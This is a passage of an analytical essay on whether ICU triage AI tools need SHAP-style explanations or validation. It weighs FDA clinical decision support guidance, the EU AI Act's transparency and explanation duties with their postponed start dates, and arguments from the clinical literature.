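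*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives examples of software that is a device. One detects sepsis and alerts a clinician. Another predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant to help with planning before the operation.

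A tool that helps decide who gets an ICU bed tonight is much closer to the first two examples, so adding a SHAP chart would not exempt it. A tool for planning discharges a day ahead might have a better case for exemption because its decisions are less urgent. But if it analysed continuous readings from a bedside monitor, it would fail the first criterion, which excludes software that analyses such signals.

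Being a device doesn't mean that software is banned or that it must display important features. It means that the FDA oversees it. Where there is enough time for review, a feature list provides only part of what the agency recommends:

| What the FDA recommends providing | What a typical SHAP list provides |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Nothing |
| The required inputs, why they matter, how to obtain them and how good the data must be | The names of some inputs |
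| A plain-language account of how developers built and tested the model, on which patients and with what results | Nothing |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | The readings that moved the score, but usually no warning about missing ones |

The FDA also expects a recommendation's inputs to include all material information. CORONET's advice about Christine would have fallen short because the tool did not account for her recent chemotherapy. The agency advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the facts most relevant to the decision first, much as the Bristol ICU staff requested.

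### What EU rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires transparency from AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) quote Article 13 as requiring "sufficient transparency to enable users to interpret the system's output" and use it appropriately. They point out that the Act sets no specific level of explainability. They read it as requiring developers to give users relevant documentation and information, but not requiring explanation tools such as SHAP.

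On that reading, a feature list is neither necessary nor enough. It could help a doctor interpret one score, but to use the score appropriately, the doctor also needs to know which patients the model suits and how often it is wrong.

These duties do not apply yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to safety components covered by EU product law from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

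It is not obvious which date applies to an ICU triage tool. The Act's 2024 list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, but triage software can also be a medical device under EU product law. For devices, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments let the European Commission limit specific duties, including those in Article 13, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this covers.

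Article 86 gives patients a separate right to an explanation. If a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for this explanation. It must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

The start date for this right is less clear. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter have been delayed, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands for anything not postponed, so on a plain reading Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among the postponed sections,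 so patients may not be able to use the right in practice until December 2027.

A SHAP chart would not be a sufficient answer to a patient who asked for an explanation of a triage decision. Suppose an intensivist refuses a bed to a man with a high predicted risk of death. The chart might show that his age and low albumin raised the prediction. But the intensivist may have refused mainly because the man seemed too frail to survive on a ventilator, or because another patient stood to gain more from the bed. The hospital can explain the decision only if the intensivist recorded those reasons and how much the score mattered.

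The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also requires organisations to tell people about automated decision-making and its logic. Abgrall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

### Explanation or validation?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. It favours thorough validation instead, meaning tests of how well a model performs on patients it was not trained on. Abgrall and colleagues, writing for intensive care doctors, give arguments for and against explanations.

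One argument for requiring explanations is accountability. Abgrall and colleagues ask how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they don't fully understand. The question is fair, but doctors have to answer for the decision, and a list of feature contributions can't show that the decision was right. Doctors would benefit more from knowing that the model has never been tested on patients over 85, or that it doesn't use any information about bleeding.

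A similar argument appeals to patients' rights. Abgrall and colleagues worry that opaque models could weaken informed consent and create a new paternalism in which people assume that the computer knows best. They suggest that doctors who understand how a model reaches its predictions can explain them better to patients and families. That may be true of simple models, but a family that hears "his albumin counted against him" could easily conclude that an albumin infusion would have got him a bed.

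Abgrall and colleagues come close to this mistake themselves. They cite the Danish early-warning system as an example of how explanations let doctors respond by "focusing on modifiable factors", but its charts show only which readings raised the score.

Their safety argument is stronger. They describe a model for predicting deaths in the ICU that relied partly on whether a priest had visited. If the hospital's visiting habits changed, the predictions could become wrong. But developers can find such problems before any clinician uses the model. The example supports requiring developers to audit the model and publish what they find, but it gives little reason to show clinicians a feature-importance chart while they work.

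On the other side, Abgrall and colleagues point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol and use MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. They also argue that society may be holding AI to a stricter standard than people, since decisions to admit patients to the ICU often involve intuition or hidden bias. The Geneva study supports this, because pairs of doctors who had just made a decision together barely agreed on which considerations had mattered. Still, colleagues can ask a doctor follow-up questions, which they can't do with a SHAP chart.

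The comparison with paracetamol is also weak because a prediction model that works in one hospital may not work in the next, whereas a tablet probably will. Boussina and colleagues cite research showing that a widely used commercial sepsis score performed substantially worse at the University of Michigan than its developer had reported and produced too many false alarms. Hospitals therefore need to validate a model on their own patients and keep checking it. The San Diego team tracks the model's inputs and reassesses its accuracy every two weeks.

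Even local validation can miss harm to patients if it measures only the AUC. In the earlier example of condition B, the model's AUC rose while deaths doubled. To support the use of a triage model, researchers have to show that patients do at least as well when clinicians use it as when they don't. Both live studies above are weaker evidence of this than a randomised trial would be.

Supporters of explanations are right that validation measures average performance. Knowing that one alert in five is correct doesn't tell a nurse whether a particular alert is. But software can give staff information about an individual patient without a feature list. COMPOSER checks whether a patient's data resemble the cases it was trained on and labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of raising an alarm. Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this reduced false alarms by 75%. The check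 doesn't require staff to interpret a feature-importance chart, but it can't catch a mistake about a patient whose data look ordinary.

Abgrall and colleagues favour broad transparency, with explanations as one part of it. They suggest giving clinicians a "model facts" sheet covering a model's purpose, intended patients, data, tested performance and known limits. This is close to what the FDA recommends, and it is a sensible minimum for an ICU triage tool. The case for also requiring a feature-importance chart at the bedside is much weaker. The live studies can't separate the chart's effect from that of everything else the hospitals introduced, and in experiments with deliberately wrong advice, explanations gave clinicians little protection against it. A hospital that wants to offer such a chart could start by showing it for a random half of alerts.
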